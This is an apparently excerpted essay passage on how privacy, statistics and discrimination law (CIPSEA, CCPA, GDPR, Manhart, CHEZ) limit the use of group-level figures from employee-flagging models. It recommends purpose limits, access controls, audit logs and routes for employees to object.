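A US law called CIPSEA forbids federal statistical agencies to use data they collected from people under a promise of confidentiality for anything but statistical purposes, unless those people consent. It defines a statistical purpose as describing or analysing groups without identifying the people in them. Non-statistical use means using identifiable data in ways that affect the rights or benefits of a particular respondent.

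These definitions protect individuals well but give groups little protection, if any. An agency may not give immigration officers a respondent's form. But a table showing how many people of Arab ancestry live in each zip code describes groups, so producing it counts as statistics, even if the officers plan to use it for enforcement.

A clause in the Census Act might apply more broadly. It forbids anyone to use information supplied by the Census Bureau to the detriment of a respondent or another person to whom the information relates. If a table for a neighbourhood "relates" to everyone who lives there, using it to send officers to their homes could break the law. But the clause resembles the 1929 wording that failed to protect Japanese Americans in 1942. Neither act applies to a private firm that analyses its own employees.

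California's Consumer Privacy Act applies to larger businesses, and since 2023 it has covered their employees as well as their customers. It exempts "aggregate consumer information", which must describe a group, have individual identities removed, and not be reasonably linkable to any person or household. A report that four of a team's ten members were flagged would probably qualify, but a report that all ten were flagged should not, since a manager can link it to every member. The law also treats an inference used to build a profile of someone as personal information, so an employee would have the right to ask a covered firm for her own flag, but not for her team's percentage.

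### What discrimination law adds

Discrimination law can apply even when a figure about a group is accurate. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required female employees to make pension contributions about 15% higher than men's because women live longer on average. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that this broke the ban on sex discrimination at work, because an employer must treat each woman as an individual, and many women do not live longer than the average man. The ruling was against the use of a population inference, and it did not depend on whether anyone's data had leaked.

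The rule covers only some characteristics, which at the federal level include race, sex, religion, national origin, age and disability. An employer that withheld training from women because women leave more often would break it. Withholding training from people who write short messages would break it only if the practice harmed a protected group more than others and the employer could not justify it as necessary for the business. Since April 2025, a presidential order has required federal agencies to give such cases of unequal effect low priority, but employees can still bring them.

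The EU's Court of Justice has applied discrimination law to the treatment of a whole district. An electricity company in Bulgaria put its meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district, but at about eye level elsewhere. The company said that residents of the district tampered with meters. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma complained that she could not read hers. In *CHEZ* (2015), the court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. The same reasoning could help the 120 people in the shopping case who are not gay, if their country's law protected the 880 who are.

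### Setting a purpose and banning individual decisions

In most countries, these laws would do little to stop the firm from cutting a team's training budget because the team has four flags. So the firm has to set its own limits before managers see any figures.

The first limit to write down is the purpose. A useful statement specifies the decision, who will make it and when the firm will delete the figures. "Managers will use the figure to decide whether to hold a workload meeting" is precise enough for an employee to notice a breach, whereas "to improve engagement" would allow almost anything. The GDPR requires an organisation to have a specific purpose for collecting personal data. The EDPB also expects the organisation to tell people that it will anonymise their data, and not to call the results anonymous if somebody can still identify the people in them.

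But this legal duty ends once the figures really are anonymous. After that, only the firm's own promise limits their use. A new owner can drop the promise, and a legislature can override it, as Congress did with census confidentiality in 1942. The firm can protect employees from later changes only by deleting what it no longer needs.

Next, the firm should ban managers from using the figure in any decision about an individual. Recital 162 and CIPSEA set the same limit, so the idea is well established. The ban is hard to enforce because a manager cannot forget the figure and can always give another reason for turning down Ana's course. HR could compare how often managers approve training requests in teams with high and low figures, but with 20 teams, chance could hide all but a large difference.

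A manager can also obey this ban and still harm Ana by refusing training to the whole team. The ban therefore needs to cover decisions about a whole team's pay, discipline, redundancies and training too. If the firm cannot name a helpful decision that depends on the figure, it has no good reason to release it.

### Controlling who sees what and when

A percentage offers little protection if a reader can click on it and see names. The firm should block that access and delete the individual flags as soon as it has counted them. The EDPB treats immediate anonymisation and deletion as a point in an employer's favour when weighing the employer's interests against those of its staff.

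If the firm deletes the flags, however, it cannot check how many flagged people left, and Ana cannot find out whether the model was wrong about her. Deletion may not last either, because anyone with access to the model and the messages can run the analysis again. A compromise is to let someone outside management keep the flags for a fixed period, only to test the model, and to restrict access to the model as tightly as access to the flags.

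Limiting who can read a report reduces what people can infer from it, because Ana's manager knows more about her than a stranger does. The EDPB applies this logic to the engineer's salary, which only people with access to the internal report could work out. But it warns that restricted access does not by itself make data anonymous. It gives little weight to promises in a contract, since the parties can change or ignore them. An employer that makes managers sign a promise not to identify anyone should still assume that some will try.

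Choosing the right readers is also hard. A line manager can fix a team's workload but knows everyone on the team. A central HR team knows fewer of the people but may decide whom to make redundant. For a workload problem, the firm could send the figure to a director who can approve more staff and has no part in appraisals. This fails if the director forwards the figure to the line manager to ask for an explanation.

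Releasing figures late can protect people too. A manager who learns in December that a team was unhappy in June has less reason to try to find out who was unhappy, and some of the team will have moved on. But by then the firm's six-month predictions will have expired, so delay works much better for studying what caused stress last year than for warning about next month.

The firm's log of released figures should also record who opened each one and which filters they used, so that somebody can investigate a complaint. However, the log won't show what a manager later told a colleague about a figure. Somebody also has to read the log, preferably a person who doesn't report to the managers in it. If the log stores results as well as queries, it can contain figures that the firm withheld, and it needs the same protection as those figures.

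### Letting people object

The firm should show each team its figure and the error rates when the manager sees them, so that the team can contest the figure or add an explanation, such as that its messages were gloomy in March because a customer went bankrupt. Someone other than the manager should then decide whether to correct or withdraw the figure. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences would go further by requiring the firm to justify the analysis before running it.

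Individual objections can undo the group's protection. Suppose the six unflagged members of Ana's team ask for their own results and tell the manager they have no flag. The manager now knows that the other four do, even though they said nothing. Even two or three such announcements put pressure on everyone else to do the same. Employees should be able to challenge their own results privately, through HR or a union, and the firm should forbid managers from asking about those results.

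The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus could make it harder to challenge individual results in the EU. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have requested their own data to defend their rights at work. An employee who could not get her flag would find it much harder to show that a manager had relied on it.

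The people described should also have a say before the firm starts. A German works council can bargain over the purpose, the minimum group size and the ban on discipline, and can go to conciliation if the firm refuses. Elsewhere in the EU, under the GDPR, organisations assessing a high-risk use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned, where appropriate, but do not have to agree with them. Works councils are almost unknown in the United States, where far more managers in the OECD survey reported using software for discipline. Where there is a union, it can negotiate similar terms.

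Representatives can also overlook people. A works council elected mostly by day staff might accept a report that makes the small night shift easy to single out. The charity with the map of people who avoid hospitals has no elected body to ask. It could consult a patients' group, but the people most afraid of deportation are the least likely to come to a meeting. The charity should therefore ask clinic workers and interpreters whom these people already trust to raise objections for them.
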